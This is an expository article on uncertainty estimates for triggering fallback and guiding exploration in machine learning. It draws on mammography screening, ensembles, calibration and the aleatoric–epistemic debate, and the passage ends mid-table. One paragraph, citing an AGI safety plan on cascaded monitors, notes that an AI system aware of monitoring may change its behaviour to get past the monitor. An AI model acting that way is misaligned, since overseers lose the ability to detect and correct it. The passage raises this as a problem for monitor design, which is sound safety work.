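# Uncertainty estimation for triggering fallback in deployed machine learning systems

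## Uncertainty estimates and the two uses made of them

A machine-learning model can produce, with each output, a number that estimates how likely that output is to be wrong. Uncertainty estimation is the study of how to compute these numbers and how far to trust them. In deployed systems, engineers use them to trigger a fallback. Instead of acting on the model's output, the system may then give no answer, call a person, stop, or switch to a simpler method. Engineers also use the numbers during training to decide which examples or situations the model should learn from next.

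### A system that hands over when unsure

Breast screening in Germany offers a working example of fallback. Two radiologists independently read every woman's mammograms, most of which show no cancer. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed an approach called decision referral, in which a neural network scores each examination from 0 (nothing suspicious) to 1 (highly suspicious). The software classes an examination as normal if its score is below a lower threshold and raises an alarm if it is above an upper one. It does not classify examinations that score in between, and the radiologist decides those alone.

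The network is the model, and the radiologist is the fallback. The network's suspicion score is the trigger score, the number that a system computes for each input and compares with a threshold. Here there are two thresholds, because the network can be confident that an input is suspicious or confident that it is not.

On its own, the network was less accurate than a single radiologist. At two screening sites that had supplied none of its training images, it found 84.6% of the cancers that the programme had detected and correctly passed 91.3% of the normal examinations, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the radiologist. When Leibig and colleagues simulated decision referral with the same network, the figures rose to 89.8% and 94.3%, and the software correctly cleared 63% of examinations by itself. The gain was possible because the network was more accurate than the radiologists when its score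 was extreme. The simulation assumed that radiologists accept all of the network's confident predictions, but in practice they do not accept every one.

Vara, the Berlin company that funded that work, sells a system with this design. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied its use in the screening of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal and flagged 1.5% as suspicious enough for an alarm. Its coverage, the share of inputs on which a model acts without falling back, was therefore about 58%. Radiologists still read every examination, and the alarm appeared only after a radiologist had judged the images unsuspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. The study was not randomised, and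 some radiologists preferred to use the software for examinations it had already tagged as normal, so the comparison depends on a statistical correction for that preference.

The alarm led to 204 cancer diagnoses that the first reading would have missed. Radiologists in the same group also found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged as normal. Those 20 are missed failures, which are errors on inputs where the system did not fall back. There may have been more, since a cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed would be found only in later years.

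### Where the scores come from

The last layer of a typical classifier outputs one raw number per class. Suppose a network gives a photograph scores of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The softmax function raises *e* to each of these powers, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. It then divides each result by their sum, about 11.2, to get probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The largest probability is a common trigger score. In this example, the system answers "cat" if the threshold is 0.6 and falls back if it is 0.7.

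That arithmetic doesn't ensure that such a network is right 66% of the time when its top probability is 0.66. A probability is calibrated when it matches the observed frequency, so that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are right. Uncalibrated networks can be badly wrong at high confidence. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows an image classifier that misidentified one photograph as a typewriter keyboard with a probability of 83%, and another as a stone wall with 88%.

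To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by stated probability and compare that probability with the share of answers that were right. If 70 of 100 answers given a probability of 80% are right, that group has a gap of 0.10. The average gap over all groups is the expected calibration error. Neural networks are often described as overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer image classifiers were underconfident on familiar kinds of images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an error of 0.094, which fell to 0.016 after temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by one constant before the softmax step. In the cat example, dividing by 0.5 raises the top probability from 0.66 to 0.86, and dividing by 2 lowers it to 0.50. Engineers fit the constant on held-out data, and it suits inputs that resemble those data. Hekler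 and colleagues found that temperature scaling could worsen calibration on severely corrupted images.

Calibration is also not enough to make a good trigger. A model that is right on 70% of inputs and assigns 70% confidence to each is perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold can separate its mistakes from its successes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the performance of a system that abstains on its most uncertain inputs depends on how the score ranks the inputs.

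A single probability has another limit, which shows up when several models look at the same input. An ensemble is a set of models, often five, that engineers train separately from different random starting points. Take two photographs for which the members of an ensemble give these probabilities of "cat":

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
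| First photograph | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Second photograph | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The averages are identical, but the standard deviation is about 0.01 for the first photograph and 0.38 for the second. The networks in the ensemble give similar answers on inputs that resemble many training examples, but they extrapolate differently on unfamiliar inputs, so their answers diverge.

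Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call ensembles the gold standard in their survey of such methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, though they note that the advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated. The drawback is that five members need five training runs. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs only one. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on when the network makes predictions and to run each input through several times. Every pass uses a slightly different network, so the predictions vary, and their variation serves as the spread. But because all of these networks come from one trained model, their predictions tend to be too similar, above all on inputs far from the training data, where disagreement would be most useful.

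### Chance and ignorance

The two photographs illustrate a distinction that recurs throughout the subject. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) bases this distinction on a definition of uncertainty as expected loss. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action, given the model's current beliefs. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 20% and bets on a dry day should expect to lose one such bet in five, and that expected loss is his total uncertainty about the bet. What counts as a loss depends on the decision, so two people with the same beliefs may need different measures of uncertainty if they face different decisions.

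Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of the loss that would remain if the true probabilities were known. The usual example is a coin toss, where a person who knows the coin is fair will still call it wrongly half the time. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that better knowledge would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate it by asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A reader who knows no Swahili will also guess wrong half the time, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

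With an ensemble, practitioners usually estimate aleatoric uncertainty from how uncertain the members' individual predictions are, and epistemic uncertainty from how much those predictions disagree. The first photograph is like the coin, since all five models give a probability near one half, perhaps because the image is too blurred for anyone to tell. The second is like the Swahili word, since most of the models make fairly confident predictions that contradict each other.

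The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than these examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when the learner has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has a second. The uncertainty that seemed due to chance given only the first measurement was due to missing information. Similarly, a shadow on a mammogram that no reader could classify from the X-ray images may be clear on ultrasound. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes equating epistemic uncertainty with reducible uncertainty.

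Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that the source of a model's uncertainty may be irrelevant if the model has to answer immediately. The source matters when the system can decline to decide or can act to reduce its uncertainty.

### What a system can fall back on

The simplest fallback is abstention, in which the system gives no answer. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, distinguish two reasons to abstain, which correspond roughly to chance and ignorance. A system may abstain because an input is close to the boundary between two classes, or because it is far from anything in the training data. One medical system they cite withholds predictions for patients younger than those it was trained on.

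In deferral, someone or something else decides. A small model that uses little energy can handle the easy inputs and pass the hard ones to a larger model. A person can also take over, as the radiologists do, and may have information that the model lacks, such as further test results. But people cost money, have time for only so many cases, and make inconsistent decisions. Ruggieri and Pugnana also list telling the user how uncertain an output is, which counts as a fallback only if the user then acts differently.

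Other systems revert to a simpler method. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learned controller for video streaming. The controller outperformed other methods when network conditions matched those of its training, but did worse than simple hand-written rules when conditions differed. They monitored the controller's uncertainty as it ran and switched to a simple default rule when the uncertainty rose. In preliminary tests, this kept much of the benefit of learning and avoided the bad performance in unfamiliar conditions.

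*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains why stopping is not always the safest fallback. If a monitor detects a self-driving car steering towards a wall, blocking the car's next command does not help, because the car is still moving and something has to steer it. Handing control to a simpler, more reliable driver can also fail if the first driver has already brought the car into a situation that the second cannot manage. A fallback therefore has to be safe when it starts from the states in which the trigger will fire.

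### One estimate, two jobs

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their users and developers intend, have wanted uncertainty estimates for fallback and for exploration, which means choosing actions or examples during training for what the model can learn from them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes both uses. In its scheme, a reward model learns from a user's feedback on an agent's behaviour to predict how good an outcome is, and the agent learns to pursue the outcomes that the reward model rates highly. Uncertainty estimates for these ratings would help to automate the choice of which states to ask the user about during training. This is active learning, the form of exploration in which the learner picks the examples to have labelled. When uncertainty was large, for instance on inputs unlike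 the training data, the agent could also defer to the human or choose cautiously.

The same uncertainty estimate can sometimes be used both to choose questions during training and to trigger fallback after deployment. For example, a household robot's reward model might have been trained on hundreds of ratings of wiped counters and none of rearranged medicines. High uncertainty about the medicines is a reason to ask the user about them during training, and to leave them where they are after deployment.

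Leike and colleagues nevertheless linked the two uses to different technical properties. They said that separating epistemic from irreducible uncertainty can help with active learning, and they linked cautious decisions to calibration. They also judged the estimates available in 2018 too poor for reliable behaviour on inputs outside the training distribution, where the agent would most need to be cautious.

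Seven years later, Shah and colleagues described the same two uses in Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across a wide range of tasks). They write that training and monitoring both benefit from, and "may even require", models that maintain uncertainty. In training, uncertainty estimates support active learning by showing which parts of the input range most need more examples. In monitoring, they help decide when to escalate. A monitor that is cheap to run checks everything an AI system does and passes suspicious or unclear cases to slower, more expensive monitors, so its uncertainty estimates must show when its own judgement is not good enough.

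For that purpose, Shah and colleagues want the monitor's probabilities to be calibrated against the most reliable oversight available, and they warn that monitors built from general-purpose language models are not automatically calibrated in this way. A harder problem is that an AI system that can tell it is being monitored may change its behaviour to get past the monitor. Most uncertainty estimation methods assume that the source of their inputs does not react to them.

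Neither group examined whether the best score for choosing questions is also the best for deciding when to hand over. It may not be, since Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, tested a family of uncertainty measures on abstention, detection of unfamiliar inputs and active learning, and found that the best measure depended on the task. The household robot is a case where the two uses might need different scores. If its user likes the radio on some mornings and off on others, with no discernible pattern, the reward model will stay uncertain however often the robot asks. It is unclear whether that uncertainty should count as a reason to hold back, a reason to ask again, or both, and whether the robot could determine this from a single estimate.

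## Why exploration and fallback need different quantities

If a household robot's user has no fixed habit with the radio, asking about it again would achieve nothing. The robot may still be wise to leave the radio alone if silence bothers the user less than unwanted music. The same uncertainty can therefore justify holding back without justifying another question.

### What each decision compares

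In exploration, a label is worth acquiring if it could change the model's predictions and so lower the loss on later inputs. If the outcome is random and the model already predicts the right probabilities, no label can do this, however large the loss. The value of exploring an input therefore depends on how much the expected loss would fall once its label was known, and the current loss is only an upper bound on that value.

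Fallback is a decision about the current input. If the system acts and is wrong, the damage is the same whether the error came from chance or from ignorance. Falling back also has a loss, since a stopped car blocks traffic and a radiologist's time costs money. The general rule is to act when the expected loss of acting is no greater than the expected loss of falling back. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, trace the rule to work by C. Chow in 1970, which assumed that the true probabilities were known and that fallback had a fixed loss. When only the model's beliefs about those probabilities are available, the system should compare that fixed loss with total uncertainty, which is the sum of the uncertainty from chance and from ignorance.

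Exploration and fallback also call for opposite responses to uncertainty. A learner that explores seeks out uncertain cases, and in a simulator it may take an action precisely because the result is hard to predict. A deployed system avoids acting on such cases. Engineers need two separate estimates, rather than one with its sign reversed, because two inputs can have the same expected loss even though a label would reduce that loss for only one of them.

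### The same total, divided differently

The simplest loss function, zero-one loss, charges 1 for a wrong answer and nothing for a right one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* gives the three kinds of uncertainty for this loss. With an ensemble, they are:

- **Total uncertainty:** average the members' probabilities for each class, take the largest average, and subtract it from 1.
- **Aleatoric uncertainty:** subtract each member's own largest probability from 1, then average the results over the members.
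- **Epistemic uncertainty:** total minus aleatoric.

Let *p*ₘ(*k*) be the probability that member *m* gives class *k*, and let *p̄*(*k*) be the average over members. Total uncertainty is 1 − maxₖ *p̄*(*k*). Aleatoric uncertainty is the mean over *m* of 1 − maxₖ *p*ₘ(*k*). Epistemic uncertainty is the mean over *m* of maxₖ *p*ₘ(*k*), minus maxₖ *p̄*(*k*).

The table shows an example with two classes and an ensemble of two members. It gives the probability that each member assigns to class 1 on two inputs.

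| | Member A | Member B | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Second input | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The best answer for both inputs is class 1, which will be wrong 45% of the time. If a safe stop has a loss of 0.2, the system should stop on both, regardless of the values in the last two columns.

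They do matter when deciding whether to buy a label. Suppose members A and B are equally credible accounts of inputs like the second one, and a person labels one such input. If the label is class 1, Bayes' rule raises the weight on member A from 0.5 to 0.86, and the average probability of class 1 rises to 0.84. If the label is class 2, the average drops to 0.19. The expected loss of acting on the next such input falls from 0.45 to 0.175. It is below 0.2 with either label, so the system can now act where it previously had to stop. On the first input the members agree exactly, so a label would change neither their weights nor their average.

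The label helps less than the drop from 0.45 suggests, because without it the system would have fallen back, with a loss of 0.2. The label therefore reduces the loss by 0.025 on each later input of the same kind. Exploration is less valuable when the loss from fallback is low.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* warns that the zero-one formulas give zero epistemic uncertainty whenever all members favour the same class, even if their confidence differs widely. If members A and B had given class 1 probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, total and aleatoric uncertainty would both be 0.25. Zero epistemic uncertainty is correct for a system that has to answer, because learning which member was right would not change the answer. But a system that can stop for a loss of 0.2 would do better to act if member A is right and stop if member B is, so learning which is right would cut its expected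 loss from 0.2 to 0.125. The formulas therefore omit the value of this information to a system with a fallback, unless the designer counts stopping among the available actions when defining the loss.

### An agent drawn to fog

In *Quick and Accurate Affordance Learning*, Scholz, Bertram and colleagues (2024) showed experimentally what happens when an agent explores by the wrong quantity. Their simulated agent, a small round vehicle with four jets, has to learn how its surroundings affect its movements. It can learn to predict how obstacles block it and how force fields push it left or right. In a patch of fog, however, its position readings are corrupted by random noise that it cannot learn to predict.

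Five networks each predicted an average and a spread for how far the vehicle would move next. After every round of training, the vehicle replaced the oldest 5% of its training data with new journeys, chosen to maximise one of three scores. The first score was the networks' average predicted spread, a measure of noise. The second was the disagreement among their predicted averages. The third was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each network's whole predicted distribution lies from the pooled distribution of all five, and so includes disagreement about the spread.

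The vehicle that followed predicted noise spent the most time in the fog and ended with the worst predictions in the learnable areas. The one that followed disagreement among the averages partly avoided the fog. The one that followed the Jensen–Shannon score avoided the fog most, learned fastest and made the best predictions. The experiment was small, with five random starts per condition. Scholz and colleagues also adjusted the test data after seeing that exploring vehicles moved more slowly than randomly driven ones, and they restricted the test to the learnable areas. The ranking therefore holds for predictions of learnable effects at low speed, which exploration was meant to improve.

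The ranking could well reverse for fallback. A real vehicle should slow down where it cannot determine its position, and predicted noise is high in those places. The Jensen–Shannon score is low there once the networks agree on how noisy the fog is, so a vehicle that used only this score to trigger fallback would not slow down.

### When the fallback is an expert

So far the fallback has been a stop with a fixed loss, and the argument depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that the system defers to an ideal expert, who knows the true probabilities but cannot predict chance events any better than anyone else. The expert still makes errors because of aleatoric uncertainty, and also charges a fee. The expected loss is the total uncertainty if the system acts, and the aleatoric uncertainty plus the fee if it defers. The aleatoric part cancels, so the system should defer only when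 epistemic uncertainty exceeds the fee.

This is a serious objection to the claim that fallback needs total uncertainty. With a fee of 0.2 for deferring, the system should defer on the second input, where the expert would reduce its expected loss by 0.35, and answer the first itself, because the expert would also be guessing there.

Franc and Paplham prove a theorem to the same effect. They judge a predictor by its regret, which is how much its loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor using the true probabilities. If declining to answer counts as a fixed amount of regret, the best rule is to decline when epistemic uncertainty exceeds that amount. This rule accepts even very noisy inputs if the model does nearly as well on them as the ideal predictor.

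They tested their epistemic rule on artificial data, fitting cubic curves to noisy points and averaging over 3,000 trials. It gave the lowest regret at every training set size. With few training points, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty came from lack of knowledge. With many points, most of it came from noise, and the total-uncertainty rule declined inputs on which more knowledge would not have helped. The epistemic rule is designed to minimise regret, so this result is stronger evidence that the mathematics is correct than that the rule is the right one to use. If a system's only fallback is to stop, its errors do the same harm whether or not an ideal predictor would also have made them.

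Few real experts fit the ideal. Some have information that the model lacks, such as an ultrasound scan. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, points out in its appendix that such extra measurements can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The gain from deferring is then larger than the epistemic part. Other experts are tired or less accurate than the model, and the gain is smaller or negative. The table works through four fallbacks for the two inputs, where acting on either input incurs a loss of 0.45.

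| Fallback | Cost on first input | Cost on second input | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe stop costing 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Stop on both |
| Ideal expert, fee 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.30 | Defer only the second |
| Expert with an extra test, wrong 5% of the time, fee 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Defer both |
| Expert wrong 30% of the time, fee 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Act on both |

The right quantity therefore depends on both the purpose and the fallback. In every row, total uncertainty is one side of the comparison. The other side depends on the fallback, and it equals aleatoric uncertainty plus a fee only when the fallback is the ideal expert.

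Epistemic uncertainty is also harder to estimate correctly than total uncertainty. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that current methods leave out a model's bias, the errors that all plausible versions of the model share. The methods then count some of the model's ignorance as noise, so a system that defers when epistemic uncertainty is high would keep some cases it should have handed over. Counting ignorance as noise does not change the total, so a fallback rule based on total uncertainty avoids this error, though it can still miss cases where the model is confidently wrong.

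### Predicting one outcome and predicting several

The difference can also be stated in terms of marginal and joint predictions. A marginal prediction gives probabilities for a single outcome, and a joint prediction gives probabilities for a combination of outcomes. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with two agents that predict the tosses of a possibly biased coin. The first takes the chance of heads to be two thirds on every toss. The second gives probability two thirds to a coin that always lands heads and one third to a coin that always lands tails.

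Both agents put the chance of tails on the next toss at one third. The first agent puts the chance of ten tails in a row at (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049, while the second still puts it at one third. After seeing one toss, the second agent would know how every later toss will land, but the first agent's estimate for the next toss would still be one third.

The two inputs in the earlier example differ in the same way, although the marginal prediction is 0.55 for both. For the first input, the chance that two labels for inputs of that kind agree is 0.505, close to the chance that two coin flips match. For the second, it is 0.825, because one label is strong evidence about the next.

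Exploration depends on these links between outcomes. Wen and colleagues prove this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice in which an agent picks one of *K* options at each step and receives a reward. Every option but the last gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability each time. The last gives either always 1 or always 0, and the two cases are equally likely under the agent's initial beliefs. The best plan is to try the last option first, keep choosing it if the reward is 1, and otherwise switch to any other. But the marginal prediction for every option is the same, a one-half probability of a reward of 1, so an agent that has only marginal predictions cannot identify the informative option and needs a number of steps proportional to *K* to find the best policy.

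Good joint predictions are enough to avoid this. Wen and colleagues analyse a version of Thompson sampling, a method in which the agent draws one plausible account of the world from its beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that account were true. They measure regret as the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Suppose the agent's joint predictions of *τ* rounds of outcomes have an average error of at most *ε* (in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). Then over *T* steps the regret is at most

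√(½ *K T* log *K*) + (*K*/√(2*τ*) + √(2*ε*)) *T*.

The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling, and it becomes negligible per step as *T* grows. The other terms account for predicting only *τ* rounds and for errors in those predictions.

If just one step remained, all the options in that bandit would be equally good, and using marginal predictions would not reduce the reward. The same is true of a single fallback decision when falling back incurs a fixed loss. Wen and colleagues also show that a decision whose reward depends on *τ* outcomes falls short of the best possible reward by at most √(2*ε*), where *ε* is now the error of the joint prediction for those outcomes. When *τ* is 1, an accurate marginal prediction is therefore enough. Deferral to an ideal expert is the exception, because the expert's value depends on how the members differ, which cannot be recovered from their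 average.

#### Networks built for joint predictions

An ordinary classifier gives only marginal predictions. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, use the example of a network that predicts whether a random person will call a drawing a rabbit or a duck, and gives each a probability of one half. This could be because the drawing is ambiguous, in which case two people's answers will agree half the time, or because the network has had too little training to tell which answer everyone would give.

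An epistemic neural network has an extra, randomly drawn input called the epistemic index. To make a joint prediction, the system multiplies the probabilities of the separate outcomes while holding the index fixed, then averages these products over many draws of the index. If the output changes with the index, the outcomes become dependent in the joint prediction. An ensemble is a special case in which the index is the member's number.

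Osband and colleagues also designed a form that needs less computation, the epinet. This small network takes in the index and internal features of an existing classifier, and adds its output to the classifier's. One part of the epinet stays fixed, so that predictions vary with the index from the start, and another part is trained to make the combined predictions plausible for every likely value of the index. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a classifier with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. The epinet hardly changed the classifier's marginal predictions. It therefore offers a large gain for exploration with little added computation, but would do little for a system that only has to decide whether to stop on the next photograph.

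#### Many copies failing together

The claim that fallback needs only marginal predictions is weakest when many copies of one system are running. Imagine 1,000 driverless cars that meet an unfamiliar kind of roadworks, each with a 1% chance of failure. We could believe that the failures are independent, or that there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that makes every car fail. The expected number of failures is 10 either way. If each failure has a loss of 1, each stop has a loss of 0.02, and the total loss is the sum of these, every car should drive on under both beliefs, so the marginal prediction is enough.

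The total loss from several failures often differs from the sum of their individual losses. If recovery crews can clear 50 cars before the streets jam, only the shared fault threatens a jam, and an operator who looks only at each car's 1% risk will miss it. Fallbacks can also coincide, as they did when many Waymo cars stopped during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The operator then has a single decision whose loss depends on many outcomes. Wen and colleagues give a small example in which a service recommends two films and succeeds if the user likes at least one. If each film has a 62% chance of pleasing a user, there is more than a 10% chance that neither will. Two films with a 50% chance each do better if they appeal to opposite types of user, because one of them is almost certain to please.

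With joint predictions, the operator can also see a less disruptive option than stopping the whole fleet, which is to send one car through first. The first car's outcome shows what would happen to the other 999 under the shared-fault belief, but reveals almost nothing about them under the independent belief. Sending it would be exploration during deployment, and its value again depends on how the outcomes are linked.

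### The dispute over the split

If fallback needs one quantity, exploration another and deferral perhaps a third, the two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" may not be enough. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues, makes this criticism. It lists four things that researchers want to discuss: how uncertain a model's prediction is, how much that uncertainty would fall with new data, how well the model performs, and how much the data vary. Researchers have used the two terms for all four, with several formulas for each term.

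*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) gives an example in which two definitions of epistemic uncertainty produce opposite results. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one that assigns probability 1 to "yes" and another that assigns probability 1 to "no". Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among plausible models, but close to zero if it depends on how many plausible models remain.

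Bickford Smith and colleagues start from the decision instead. They define total uncertainty as expected loss, and its reducible part as the amount that loss is expected to fall after a stated quantity of new data. To calculate the reducible part, a designer has to specify a loss function, a learning method and a policy for gathering the data. Different policies give different answers, so in their view no part of the uncertainty is reducible independently of how the data is gathered.

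The most widely used measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between a model's parameters and its next observation, known in active learning as BALD. In simulations where the true answer could be calculated, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD could be a poor estimate of the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, which is how researchers often interpret it. Yet BALD is better than predictive entropy, a measure of total uncertainty, at choosing examples to label, even in experiments where entropy came closer to the reduction from unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues explain that BALD suits this kind of exploration because it tracks how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next observation, and active learning proceeds a few labels at a time.

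*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, by Robin Young, proves that the standard use of mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty contradicts the textbook definition of it as the uncertainty that more training data would remove. In a version of the paper's construction set in clinics, all the training data come from one clinic, where each patient's outcome is a fair coin flip. At a second clinic, every patient has the same outcome, good or bad with equal probability, and the first clinic's records contain no clue as to which. All the uncertainty about the second clinic is epistemic when measured by mutual information, yet it can be removed by seeing one patient from that clinic and not by adding any number of records from the first.

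For exploration, where the data come from can matter more than how many there are. If a small share of ordinary records came from the second clinic, the number of records needed to learn anything would grow in inverse proportion to that share. Young also proves that ensembles can miss this kind of uncertainty. In some networks that learn from many data sets to predict directly from a new one, the ensemble members' disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. In some others that fit one data set exactly, the disagreement reflects the scale of the random starting weights, a scale that engineers choose.

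In the clinic example, every member of an ensemble of the first type would give a probability of one half for the second clinic. A system with a safe stop would still stop, because total uncertainty is 0.5. A system that deferred only when the members disagreed would guess, even though a doctor from the second clinic would know the outcome.

Defenders of the split accept much of this but draw a different conclusion. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reports a reply from Yusuf Sale and colleagues that the distinction was always relative to a stated set-up. Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on whether the set-up allows more data, extra features or a richer class of models, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another. On this view, the critics have found faults in particular formulas but not in the distinction itself.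 *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes a similar argument and notes that reliability engineers had already observed that a richer model can capture structure in what had looked like noise.

Alamri and colleagues take a position between the two. They keep the terms but require anyone who calls uncertainty reducible to name the resource that would reduce it. In one experiment, they trained networks with only one or two hidden units to separate two classes with a curved boundary. Even with 20,000 examples, the networks' predictions remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. An observer who saw that more data did not help would have blamed noise for the excess uncertainty, but wider networks removed it.

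A second experiment raises a problem for the decision-based measures as well. A network trained on few examples was overconfident, and training it on more examples increased its uncertainty but brought its predictions closer to the truth. An exploration rule that rewards only reductions in uncertainty would score those extra examples as harmful. Before the network received them, a fallback rule would miss errors, because an overconfident model has low total uncertainty on inputs that it gets wrong. This is compatible with Bickford Smith and colleagues' conclusion that a model's own uncertainty cannot show whether to trust the model, and that somebody has to check its predictions against outcomes.

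The difference between the camps matters little in practice for a system that incurs a fixed loss when it stops, since neither side disputes the total uncertainty. It matters more for a system that hands cases to a person. The designer then needs to estimate how much lower the person's expected loss would be than the system's on a given input, rather than use epistemic uncertainty as a substitute, as may be tempting. This estimate requires records of the person's own decisions.

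## Uncertainty measures compared on both tasks

If fallback and exploration need different quantities, a measure that does well at one should often do badly at the other. Researchers can check this by testing the same measures on both. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Paul Hofman, Yusuf Sale and Eyke Hüllermeier used three tasks: abstaining, detecting unfamiliar inputs, and choosing examples to label. The first two are closely related because both are done by comparing a score with a threshold, as Gillis and Trappenberg note.

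The measures came from zero-one loss, log loss and Brier loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so it penalizes confident errors most. Brier loss is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Each loss yields a total, an aleatoric and an epistemic measure, for nine in all. The abstention test used all nine, but the other two tests used only the three epistemic measures.

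### Abstaining: rank by the loss that counts

In the abstention test, a system answers its least uncertain inputs first. Its selective risk is the average loss on the inputs it answers, which depends on its coverage, the share of inputs it answers. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier judge the whole ranking of inputs by averaging the selective risk over every level of coverage, and a lower average is better.

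If a system answers three inputs with expected losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in that order, its selective risk is 0.1 after one input, 0.2 after two and 0.3 after three, an average of 0.2. In the opposite order, the selective risk is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, an average of 0.4. Answering the inputs with the smallest expected losses first gives the lowest average, because the first input's loss counts at all three stages and the last input's at only one.

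The proof extends this to *n* inputs. The loss of the *j*th-ranked input has a weight proportional to 1/*j* + 1/(*j*+1) + … + 1/*n*, which shrinks as *j* grows. By the rearrangement inequality, the weighted sum of losses is lowest when the smallest losses have the largest weights. The best ranking therefore orders inputs from lowest to highest expected loss, under whichever loss function is used to judge the answers.

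A system has no access to its true expected losses. Its best estimate from its own beliefs is total uncertainty under the same loss function. This estimate is only as accurate as those beliefs, so a model that is confidently wrong will rank some of its worst errors among its most certain predictions.

The main experiment used CoverType, a data set for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land from map data. The model was a random forest, an ensemble of 20 decision trees. The table gives the average selective risk, based on errors, for each measure used as the trigger score.

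| | Log | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Aleatoric | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
| Epistemic | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.233 |

The matched measure, total uncertainty under zero-one loss, did best, and epistemic uncertainty under log loss (mutual information) did worst. On a second data set, of poker hands, the matched measure again came first with a score of 0.156 (lower is better), while every aleatoric or epistemic measure scored 0.193 or more.

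The experiments support using total uncertainty more strongly than they support matching the measure to the loss. On CoverType, when answers were scored with log loss or Brier loss, a different total measure beat the matched one by 0.001 or 0.002, well within the variation between runs. On the poker-hand data, the zero-one measure beat the log-loss measure by 0.156 to 0.171, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

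### Detecting unfamiliar images

For the second task, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from other collections and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher on the images from outside CIFAR-10.

They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, this curve plots the share of unfamiliar images flagged against the share of familiar images flagged by mistake. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. A deployed system uses only one threshold, so two scores with the same AUROC can still produce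 different numbers of false alarms.

The results for an ensemble of five networks were:

| Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Brier epistemic | Zero-one epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
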